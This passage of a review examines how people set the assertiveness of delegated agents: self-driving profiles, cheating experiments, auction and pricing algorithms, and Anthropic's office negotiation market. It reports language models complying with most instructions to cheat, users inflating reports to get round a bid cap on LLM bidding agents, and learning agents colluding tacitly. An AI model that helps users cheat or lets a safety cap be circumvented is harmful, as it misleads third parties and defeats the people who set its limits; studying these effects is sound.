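Neither study paired a car that had automatic steering with one that didn't, as would happen on a road. Going by the payoff table, if only Ruth's car steers itself and both drivers go straight, her car would leave the road and Omar's would drive through, so she would get 7 and he would get 10. Once Omar knows this, he can go straight every time, so her safety feature makes him the more assertive driver. Ruth would only lose more by swerving early. They would still earn 17 together, compared with 14 when both cars swerve, because only one car leaves the road. Carmakers could therefore avoid some of the waste when two self-steering cars meet by adding a rule that decides which one swerves, perhaps alternating between them.

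Omar's reply can also be dangerous. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022), which Shirado co-wrote, models automated cars that always give way and human drivers who gradually adopt whatever earns them more. It proves that all the humans end up pressing ahead. In a simulated stop-sign junction, this raises the chance of a crash per encounter from 0.078%, when both cars yield, to 0.109%. In an ordinary lane change, the chance rises from 0.058% to 0.073%. The risk falls in the other two simulations, a narrow road with hazards such as falling rock and a high-speed lane change, because there it is more dangerous for both cars to slow down than for one to go first.

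## What people choose when they set a machine's behaviour in advance

An arms race can occur only if users turn the setting up. Zhang and colleagues assume this in their model, where drivers adopt whatever earns them more, and in the robot-car experiments of Shirado and colleagues the drivers had no say in their car's assistance. Other researchers have let people set a machine's behaviour in advance and compared the results with what people do when they act for themselves. People became more considerate in some of these experiments and cheated far more in others.

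### Programming a car to leave the air conditioning off

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five experiments with a total of 1,225 volunteers. Carne describes each one in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. Most of the experiments concerned car air conditioning, a small comfort for the passenger that is bad for the environment.

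Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which each of 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. The car stopped ten times, and for each stop all four players decided, at the same time and without communicating, whether to turn the air conditioning on. Half the participants decided at each stop, and the other half programmed the decision beforehand.

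This example, with invented numbers, shows why this is a dilemma. Suppose turning on the air conditioning gives the passenger 3 points but takes 1 point from each of the four players through environmental damage. A player then gains 2 points by turning it on, whatever the others do. But if all four turn it on, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1 points, whereas each would have 0 if all four left it off.

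People who programmed their cars were more likely to leave the air conditioning off. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be modest. It appeared both among people who rated themselves as selfish and among those who didn't.

The researchers propose that programming makes short-term rewards less salient, an explanation they tested in the second experiment. A passenger in a hot, stationary car feels the heat now, while the damage to the environment is remote. Someone programming the car in advance feels neither, so the heat weighs less in the decision. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says he was surprised because he had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish.

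The effect persisted in the third experiment, where participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and in the fifth, which used an abstract dilemma without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports that people who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more than people who interacted directly.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to an arms race. According to Carne, participants adjusted their programs to how their counterparts had behaved. Pacific Standard reports that programming raised cooperation whether the others were cooperative or competitive. Both can be true if people cooperate less after meeting competitive players, but those who program still cooperate more than those who act directly. In that case, a few owners who always press could make everyone who meets them less cooperative, even in a population that started out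 considerate.

The air-conditioning game also lacks the rival that every merge has. A player who leaves the air conditioning off gives up some comfort and everyone benefits a little, whereas when Ruth's car yields, Omar's car gets the gap.

### Fairer offers and fewer agreements

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had already studied bargaining in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (2018), which started from two opposite predictions. Acting through an agent might make people less fair because it puts more distance between them, or fairer because it makes them decide ahead of time and think about every situation that might arise.

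One study used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders usually reject offers of about 20%. Participants who made their offers through an agent offered more than those who made offers themselves. This was also true in a version where a rejection costs the proposer nothing, so fear of rejection can't be the whole reason.

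In the second experiment, participants received unfair offers from scripted proposers, and those who answered through an agent were more likely to reject them. In the fourth, participants bargained over several issues with a counterpart who kept making unfair offers, and those who had programmed an agent reached an agreement less often.

De Melo and colleagues count all of this as greater fairness, but for an assertiveness setting, one half of it means yielding more and the other means yielding less. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to stop the proposer from getting $8. The responder is refusing to yield, and both end up with nothing, as in a clash. Deciding in advance may therefore make people gentler when they have the upper hand and firmer when someone tries to exploit them. A considerate owner might choose a firm driving profile just to stop other drivers from cutting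 in.

In the third experiment, some participants had no agent and only stated in advance how they would respond to each possible offer. They rejected unfair offers about as readily as people with agents did, and more readily than people who decided on the spot. When people decide therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine acts for them. A Tesla owner can choose a driving profile at home or switch to Mad Max while stuck behind a lorry, and this research suggests that only choosing in advance would encourage restraint.

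### A shared target that a group can miss

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied a game in which a group tries to avoid a loss. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

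| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People playing for themselves | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people picked from a set of five | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people customised | 7 of 8 |
| People mixed with agents from successful groups | 11 of 16 |

Groups succeeded more often when everyone delegated, but the sample was small. Across the two kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups in which people played directly. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

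In this game, a selfish player does best by giving a fair share, provided the others do the same. If the other five players each give 20 units over the ten rounds, a player who also gives 20 keeps 20 for certain. A player who gives nothing causes the group to fail and has only a one in ten chance of keeping 40, an average of 4. If the others give nothing, contributing is pointless, because one player can't reach the target of 120 alone. The game is therefore closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and the players' main problem is trusting one another to keep contributing.

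Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device, because an agent sticks to its plan when a person might give in to temptation halfway through or contribute less because they feel betrayed. Of the 48 people who customised an agent, 31% made it give 2 units every round, which is a fair share. Another 41% made it compensate, for example by giving 4 when the others had given too little. Only 8% made it give nothing.

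An agent that compensates for low contributions helps the group, but it also benefits anyone who sets their own agent to give less. If one agent gives nothing and the other five make up the difference, each of the five gives 24 and leaves its owner with 16, while the free rider's owner keeps 40. Payoffs varied more in the groups with agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on delegation, suggests that this inequality may be why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

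### A dial from accuracy to profit

Experiments on cheating produced very different results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, name self-driving as one of the tasks people already delegate, and cite Tesla's Chill and Assertive modes. In their first study, 597 participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

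The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four ways of reporting:

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Entered each result personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial for the machine's goal | About 15% |

The dial had seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The closer it was set to "maximize profit", the more the program raised the reported total, to a maximum of 60.

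Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest, which leads many to pass up a dishonest gain. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write down the lie, for instance that the machine should report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. With the dial, a participant only has to express an interest in profit. The machine then determines which rolls to misreport, which puts some moral distance between the person and the lie.

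The same could be true of a driving profile. Many owners would probably say no if a menu included the question, "Should your car take a gap when this makes another driver brake hard?" But the profile name "Hurry" refers only to the owner's time and doesn't mention the effect on other drivers.

The evidence for the explanation is indirect. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards and found no clear pattern in the answers. They expected more people to delegate when the interface was vague, since it offers better cover for cheating, but in a second study of 801 participants who could decline to delegate, about half delegated whichever interface they had. Those who delegated were about as honest as participants in the first study, so the cheating wasn't a reaction to being forced to use a machine.

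The 15% figure also depends on how the researchers counted. They classified only the lowest notch as honest, and somebody who set the dial at random would land on it one time in seven, or 14%. Some participants may have seen the middle of the dial as a reasonable compromise rather than a request to lie. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reports instead, but careless choices would raise the reports too, because the dial has no notch below complete honesty. The results also held when the researchers relabelled the ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", which makes it less likely that participants were simply confused.

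In another experiment, participants chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

A human agent can refuse an instruction. People complied with about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while four language models from 2023 and 2024 complied with about 60% to 95%. Newer models may behave differently. A chauffeur might object to an order to barge into every gap, but a car set to Tesla's Mad Max profile drives as Tesla programmed it to.

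### What people want from a car that drives them

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars. Fifteen students drove in a simulator and, on a later day, rode as passengers in four simulated cars. One car drove aggressively, one defensively, one in another participant's style and one in the student's own style. The students did not know that one of the cars was copying them.

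On the whole, participants preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. But for each driving task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. They were often wrong about which style that was, and 46% to 67% failed to recognise their own driving.

There were exceptions in a lane-changing task, where several participants had left more room than even the defensive car did, and one complained about the size of the gap without knowing whose driving it was. The preferred style also varied by task, so a single profile for all roads can't match it.

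*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) tested something closer to a real assertiveness setting. Its 14 participants first drove a motorway route in a moving simulator, then let the car drive and adjusted its style on a touchscreen. The controls included how closely the car approached the one ahead before overtaking. The participants' settings made the car drive more slowly and smoothly than they had, with larger following distances. Even people who drove aggressively chose such settings, though some still chose a more assertive car than others did.

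Other researchers have found the same preference. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study, most participants favoured a passive style that adapts to traffic, and only some wanted a car that drove as they did. *MAVERIC* (2023), which presents a method for making a car drive more or less aggressively than its owner, cites earlier work in which aggressive drivers liked defensive automation even more than other drivers did.

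Some evidence supports matching the car to the driver. According to *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023), earlier studies agree that a car that imitates its driver improves the experience. In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to select 32 aggressive or defensive drivers, then gave each of them either an aggressive or a defensive simulated car. The aggressive car averaged about 52 mph where the limit was 45. Drivers trusted their car more and took over less often when its style matched their own.

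These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ma and Zhang gave each person only one car, so they measured how well people tolerated a style. Basu et al. and Shah et al. let people compare several styles. An aggressive driver may dislike a timid car enough to take over from it, yet not choose the most aggressive setting when offered several.

On this evidence, most owners would leave the setting fairly low. But the participants in these simulators were not in a hurry. Ma and Zhang paid theirs by the hour, so a slow car did not reduce their pay, and Shah and colleagues encouraged people to look for settings that felt comfortable and acceptable. Owners who prefer gentle driving may change their minds after a week of watching other cars take the gaps in traffic. Their preference may also weaken as they get used to the technology, since *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral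 Driving Style Preferences* suggests that users who trust a car more can become comfortable with a more aggressive style.

### Why the experiments disagree

The wording of the control is the best-supported explanation, because Köbis and colleagues varied the interface but kept the task the same. Moving from explicit rules to a dial reduced honesty from about 75% to 15%. The air-conditioning choice was explicit too, since participants told the car to turn it on or leave it off. When participants instead wrote free-form instructions for a language model or a person, about 25% asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules.

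But wording can't account for everything, because delegating with explicit instructions moved behaviour in opposite directions in the two experiments. People who wrote explicit rules for the die rolls were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. People who gave explicit instructions about the air conditioning were more cooperative than those who decided for themselves.

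The high starting point may be part of the reason. When 95% of people are honest without a machine, delegation can hardly raise that figure, and any mistakes or experiments with the rules will lower it.

A deeper reason may be that deciding in advance weakens whichever feeling is strongest in the moment. That would explain why programming helps the group in the hot car, where the strongest feeling is the wish for comfort, and why delegation encourages cheating with the die on the screen, where it is reluctance to type a false number. A driver at a merge feels both impatience and some embarrassment about cutting in front of a person who can see them. An owner who chooses a profile in advance feels less of both, and none of these experiments measured which feeling matters more on a road.

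People might also be more willing to harm a research budget than another person. Köbis and colleagues' tax experiment gives a rough test of this. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, a charity most of them strongly supported. About 22% of their instructions asked for some cheating, compared with about 25% for the die rolls. Having a victim made little difference, though the tasks differ in other ways and the researchers didn't expect the rates to match. The victim was also an organisation rather than a person, and participants gave written instructions instead of setting the dial.

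How selfish people make their agents may depend more on the type of conflict than on who the victim is. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people who designed agents for negotiation or trading made them more selfish than people are in person. In those settings one side's gain is largely the other's loss, as it is when two cars are heading for the same gap, whereas players in the collective-risk game succeed or fail together.

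Feedback and repetition are the hardest explanations to assess. The die-roll participants had no opponents. In the collective-risk game, people chose an agent once and could not change it. Only de Melo's volunteers could change their programs after seeing what others did, and their basic game lasted ten rounds. A car owner might encounter ten merges in a single morning, and Helbing and colleagues' players needed far more than ten rounds to change their habits.

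People might also respond by taking back control. In both the die-roll and the tax experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. An owner who dislikes how a gentle car fares in traffic can likewise drive aggressively by hand without changing the profile.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers studied the situation in which an arms race would occur, where people set how hard their machine competes with other people's machines, see how it does, and can then change the setting many times.

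An experiment could put 20 people in a group and give each a simulated car with a seven-notch dial for assertiveness. After every fifty merges with one another's cars, the owners would see their earnings and could adjust their dials. The researchers would randomly vary the wording on the dials. Some would have named settings such as Chill and Hurry, some would run from "save time" to "avoid conflict", and some would state the rule the car follows, such as taking a gap even if the other car has to brake. The researchers would also vary whether owners could see each other's settings and whether pushing ahead cost another participant real money. Another group would play every merge by hand.

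The hawk-dove payoffs would give the researchers a baseline for the results. In a first game, where the gap is worth 10 and a clash costs 40, selfish owners should end up pressing about a quarter of the time. In a second, where a clash costs only 8, they should all set the dial to its maximum. Owners who stayed well below the maximum in the second game would be giving up money to show restraint, as de Melo's results suggest they might. If owners with vaguely worded dials pressed more than a quarter of the time in the first game, while those with the explicit rule did not, the vague wording would be raising the settings.

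## Bidding and pricing agents that follow their users' reports

Advertisers and online sellers enter a figure, such as what a click is worth to them or what their product costs to make, and a program uses it to bid or plan production. They can rarely set the program's assertiveness directly, but entering a false figure can have the same effect. A program given too low a cost produces more and takes sales from its rivals, and one given too high a value for an item bids more for it.

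### The meta-game between users

In this meta-game, as Kolumbus and Nisan define it, each user has a true figure, such as a production cost, and reports either that figure or a false one to an agent. The agents then play the same game against one another many times. After every round, each agent sees what all the agents did and chooses its next action to earn as much as possible according to its user's reported figure. A user's payoff is the average over all the rounds, calculated with the true figure.

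The agents learn by *minimizing regret*. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, against the same opposing moves. If an agent earned 80 over 100 rounds and the best fixed bid would have earned 90, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A regret-minimizing agent reduces this average towards zero over time.

A user can sometimes gain by declaring a false figure to their agent. An honest declaration makes the agent work towards what the user really wants, but the agent never gives up money now to change what other agents do later. A false figure can bring about such a change by making the agent act in a way to which the others adapt. This resembles Schelling's commitment, except that the declaration can stay secret, because the opposing agent adapts to its own results.

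### Two firms that understate their costs

Suppose two firms make the same product. If they make q1 and q2 units, the price is 1 − q1 − q2, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. The owners report costs of x1 and x2 to their agents, which decide how much to produce. In this kind of market, regret-minimizing agents settle on average at the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs:

q1 = (1 + x2 − 2x1) / 3

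q2 = (1 + x1 − 2x2) / 3

If both owners report 1/2, each firm makes 1/6 and the price is 2/3. Each earns 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/36.

Now suppose the first owner reports 3/8 instead. That firm's agent raises output to 1/4, and the other agent responds to the lower price by cutting output to 1/8. The price ends at 5/8, so the first firm earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is more than 1/36, while its rival's profit falls to 1/64. The lie is profitable only because the rival's agent cuts output. If the rival had stayed at 1/6, the first firm would have earned 1/48.

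To find the best report, write the first firm's real profit in terms of the two reports. The price is (1 + x1 + x2)/3, so

profit = (1 + x2 − 2x1)(x1 + x2 − 1/2) / 9

Profit is highest where its derivative with respect to x1 is zero. This gives 2 − 4x1 − x2 = 0, or

x1 = (2 − x2) / 4

The minus sign means that each firm competes a little less aggressively when the other competes more aggressively. If the second owner lowers the reported cost by 0.1, the first owner's best report rises by 0.025. If the owners take turns replying, starting from an honest report of 0.5, their next reports are 0.375, 0.406, 0.398 and 0.400. These approach 2/5, where each report is the best reply to the other. Each firm then produces 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each firm earns 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50.

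The table shows the profits multiplied by 1,800 to give whole numbers, with the first firm's profit first.

| | Second firm reports 1/2 | Second firm reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm reports 1/2** | 50, 50 | 32, 56 |
| **First firm reports 2/5** | 56, 32 | 36, 36 |

If the owners could choose only these two reports, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With the full range, both still escalate and both lose. But if both reported 3/8, either could gain by reporting a cost closer to the true one, so they stop well short of the most aggressive report, a cost of zero, at which each would lose 100 on the table's scale.

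The firms lose, but their customers gain. The customers' benefit, meaning the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, is half the square of total output. On the same scale, it rises from 100 to 144 while the firms' combined profit falls from 100 to 72, so customers gain more than the firms lose. A rule that made both owners report honestly would therefore protect the firms at their customers' expense. This differs from a merge, where a rougher contest also hurts the drivers stuck behind it.

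Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, in any two-firm market with linear demand and a constant cost per unit, strategic reports lower the price or leave it unchanged. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were honest. Honesty is stable only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway or both have costs of zero.

A firm with much lower costs can raise its profit by driving its rival out of the market. Suppose the costs are 0.3 and 0.6. With honest reports, both firms produce and the price is about 0.63. If the lower-cost firm reports 0.2, its agent produces enough to push the price down to 0.6, and the rival stops producing because it can no longer make a profit. The lower-cost firm's profit rises from 200 to 216 on the table's scale, the rival loses its profit of 2, and buyers still gain. The buyers' gain might not last, because if the rival closed for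 good, the survivor's most profitable price would be 0.65, above the original 0.63.

Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which false reports leave both users better off, because the agents then reach a cooperative outcome that they wouldn't reach with honest reports. In another example, a version of matching pennies, one user wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Either user can gain by misreporting while the other is honest, but once both have adjusted their reports, they earn the same as if both had been honest.

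### Honest reports in auctions

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid in a second-price auction. The textbook advice is to bid below one's value in a first-price auction and to bid honestly in a second-price auction, where a bid affects only whether the bidder wins. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that people who report their values to learning agents, by contrast, do best to report honestly in first-price auctions and can gain by misreporting in second-price auctions.

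In a repeated second-price auction where one user values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, the first user's agent soon learns to always bid above 0.5, and it wins. The other agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no feedback to learn from, and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays those bids, which average about 0.27 rather than 0.5.

This low price makes lying worthwhile. A user who values the item at 0.4 and reports it honestly always loses to one who reports 0.5. If the first user reports 1 instead, they always win, pay about 0.27 and gain about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the person who values it less, and the seller gets about a third less than the 0.4 that two honest bidders would produce in the textbook auction. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) confirms the loss of revenue, describing learning agents in this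 auction as reaching a degree of tacit collusion, meaning that they keep prices low without any agreement.

In a first-price auction, the winning agent pays its own bid rather than the loser's, and it learns to bid just enough to beat its rival, which is about the rival's reported value. Someone who values the item at 0.4 but reports 1 against a rival who reports 0.5 would therefore win the item and lose about 0.1 each time. Users do best by reporting their true values. This has been proved for one item, two users and a broad class of learning algorithms, assuming the agents' bidding settles into a stable pattern, as it did in simulations.

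The result depends on the agent as well as the auction. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) considers a simpler agent that bids whatever value its user reports. With that agent, the textbook advice applies again, and users should report their true value in second-price auctions and understate it in first-price ones. A user who doesn't know how the agent works can't tell whether to overstate their value, understate it or report it truthfully.

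With two advertising slots for sale, the users can end up in a game of chicken. Kolumbus and Nisan study a first-price auction in which the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one and both users value a click at 1. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value allowed and earns about 0.83, while the other reports about 0.54 and earns 0.5. If both report very high values, both lose money. Each would prefer to be the user with the higher report, but the other user still earns only slightly less than the 0.52 or so that each would have earned if both had reported honestly.

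This arrangement reduces the auctioneer's share of the total value from 31% with honest reports to 11%. The agents' bids range from zero to half the lower report, so one user's low report keeps prices down for both. These figures come from a formula that closely matched the simulations, though Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the agents must follow it.

### Advertisers who misstate their budgets

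Advertisers often give their agents a limit, such as a total budget or a target cost per sale, instead of a value. According to *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022), the platform in today's markets supplies the automatic bidders, predicts what each advertisement is worth and writes the auction rules, while the advertiser can only set the goals.

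Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, show that advertisers can gain by misstating these limits in both first-price and second-price auctions. In their second-price example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete to appear beside four searches, which they value as follows:

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
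| **First advertiser** | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Second advertiser** | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each automatic bidder sets its bids by multiplying all its advertiser's values by one number. When the advertisers report their budgets honestly, the bidders can settle at multipliers of 0.70 and 0.91. The first advertiser wins searches 1 and 2 and pays 19.11.

If the first advertiser reports a budget of 10 instead, the bidders' multipliers can settle at 1.00 and about 0.22. The second advertiser's low multiplier keeps the prices of searches 1, 2 and 3 down, and the first advertiser wins all three for a total of 10, so it gets more and spends less. The second advertiser takes only search 4, because winning both 3 and 4 would cost it 50, just over its budget.

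In this example, the advertiser gains by lowering a setting. Li and Tang found a similar effect in second-price auctions, where an advertiser who demands a higher return on each dollar can end up better off because the change shifts everyone's bids. If a less assertive setting sometimes gets better results, users who learn from experience won't necessarily drive one another to more assertive settings.

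Li and Tang consider first-price auctions largely free of this problem. This seems to contradict Alimohammadi and colleagues because Li and Tang assume that each automatic bidder uses a single multiplier for all its bids. Under that restriction, Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that honesty is best in first-price auctions, but they warn that advertisers might still gain in other ways, such as splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

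The gain in the budget example is also uncertain. With an honest budget of 20, the bidders could instead have settled at multipliers of 1.00 and 0.40, and the first advertiser would have won the same three searches for 18.40. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the usual test compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They compare the worst results of each, then the best results of each, and prove that understating a cost target never helps in a second-price auction. For bidders that use a single multiplier, they prove this only with two advertisers. They leave out overstated targets because these could make the agent spend more per sale than the advertiser can accept.

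In practice, advertisers may have little incentive to lie. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that this is the case when competition is intense for every search. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests on real-world data in which advertisers could gain very little by misreporting their values and budgets.

Some advertisers can't report their preferences accurately even if they want to. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) studies advertisers who care about profit but can enter only a budget and a maximum bid, neither of which fully describes what they want, so they have to choose a budget strategically. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the paper shows that the price of anarchy is at most 4 for first-price auctions, which means the advertisers' choices can lose at most three quarters of the achievable value.

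### How users get round a cap

A platform might try to prevent aggressive bidding by limiting what agents can do, but Dube explains why users may respond by changing what they report. Suppose the best bid is half the item's true value, but a safety rule caps bids at 40% of the reported value. If a user values the item at 200 and reports that truthfully, the agent can bid only 80, though the best bid is 100. Reporting 250 instead raises the cap to 100.

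The cap then holds back only honest users, though they may not lose much by it. If the competing bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300, an honest user earns an average of 120 × 80/300 = 32 per auction, while one who inflates the report earns 100 × 100/300 = 33.3. But a user loses nothing by lying, and one who has learned that everyone else inflates their reports may see no reason to report honestly.

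Dube proves that no limit on an agent can have all three of these properties:

- It is *binding*: with the limit in place, an honest report doesn't produce the user's best action.
- It is *truthful*: the user can't gain by misreporting.
- It is *capability-preserving*: some report still produces the user's best action.

The proof is that if the honest report doesn't lead to the best action but another report does, the user gains by switching to that report. The theorem assumes that the agent has a single best action available and that the limit only removes actions. It also holds the other agents fixed and assumes that the platform follows its published rules.

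In the theorem, "best" means best for the user, regardless of harm to anyone else. A platform that wants to protect other people has a good reason to give up the third property and make the user's favourite action unavailable, for example by capping bids at a fixed amount whatever the user reports. It can also build the limit into the agent's choice, so that the agent picks the best allowed action for its user instead of picking freely and having its bid cut afterwards. Honest reports then remain best, though the user may still lose access to some actions.

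Dube tested these ideas on 25 language models from five companies. Each model bid for a client in a simulated first-price auction, with instructions to maximize the client's expected gain. Without telling the model, the software then counted only 40% of any amount bid above 40. When the client's true value was 200, for example, the model's best bid of 100 became 64. To get a final bid of 100, the client had to report a value of about 380.

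Inflating the report raised the client's earnings with every model. The most profitable reports averaged 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value, depending on the model, and added between 2.2 and 5.8 per auction. The largest gains were about 15% of the 37.5 that the unrestricted best bid would have earned on average.

With a fixed cap of 40, clients gained nothing by inflating their reports, but they earned 16.2 less on average than they could have without a cap. Dube also gave five of the models a menu of allowed bids. Four picked the best bid when the client was honest, so their clients had no reason to lie. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high, so its client could gain by understating the value. Telling the models the formula for the original cap worked less well. Two models adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and left their clients with more to gain from lying than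 before.

The experiment shows that people have an incentive to misreport, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Dube's software tried 25 reports for each model and picked the most profitable, which a real client would have to find by trial and error. Some people may also refuse to enter a false value, as most participants in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments refused to enter a false roll.

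### Choosing how fast an agent learns

Users can also influence an agent without giving it a false figure. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, let two firms choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. Each algorithm sets either a high or a low price, with these profits:

| | Second firm's price is high | Second firm's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm's price is high** | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
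| **First firm's price is low** | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both algorithms eventually learn to charge the low price whatever their speed. But the firms earn money while the algorithms are learning. In the example, each algorithm starts with a 90% chance of charging the high price and gradually lowers that chance.

Here, a firm that chooses the fastest algorithm to undercut its rival first lowers its own profit. Cutting its price raises a firm's profit by 1 when its rival's price is high (from 8 to 9) and by 2 when its rival's price is low (from −3 to −1). The algorithms adjust faster when there is more to gain, so when one firm cuts its price quickly, its rival's algorithm also cuts faster, and the profitable period ends sooner. Against a rival with a learning speed of 1, the best speed is about 0.91. In equilibrium, both firms choose about 0.48, and prices take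 roughly twice as long to fall as they would if both chose 1.

Both firms turn the setting down, so their customers pay high prices for longer. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough for competition authorities to check that algorithms end up at competitive prices, because firms can profit from getting there slowly.

The result reverses if undercutting gains at least as much against a high-priced rival as against a low-priced one. Each firm wants a faster algorithm, whatever the other chooses. If the software has a maximum speed, both firms choose it. If it has none, there is no equilibrium, because either firm could always gain by going faster. This is closer to an arms race than the two-firm production example, where the owners stopped at 2/5. The faster algorithms also bring prices down sooner, so customers benefit again.

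Simulations suggest that the effect of an algorithm's learning speed varies with the rest of its design. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), where firms choose both a starting strategy and a learning rate, higher learning rates tended to help the opponent more under some of the strategies. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report from ongoing work that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain equals the other's loss, users always want to learn faster, which traps them in an arms race.

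## Negotiating agents told to be tough

Advertisers and sellers have to enter false figures to make a bidding or pricing agent more aggressive, but a user of an agent built on a language model can write "negotiate hard". Giving this instruction takes no effort, so if it worked, every user would have a reason to give it.

### A market in an office

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, ran a week-long market among 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's chat system, without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and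 the employees met to exchange the goods.

One participant wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler", while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, but the main text of the write-up doesn't give the share of participants who did. The table compares their results with those of the other participants. The last column is a rough calculation from the published p-values.

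| | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Price an aggressive seller gets, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price an aggressive buyer pays | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

None of the effects is statistically significant, but the ranges are wide for a market with a median price of $12. An aggressive buyer might have saved $3 per item or overpaid by $4.

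Before the adjustment for asking prices, aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more per item. They had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounts for almost all of the difference. If they asked for more because their items were more valuable, the adjustment is right, and the tough instructions had little or no effect on price. But if they named high prices as a way to bargain hard, the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure. The $26 gap is larger than the average sale price of about $20, so more valuable goods are probably part of the explanation. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to randomly assign the same items to friendly and aggressive agents.

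The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues they would see again, and Anthropic had not designed the market to be especially competitive. Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

### Scoring prompts for warmth and dominance

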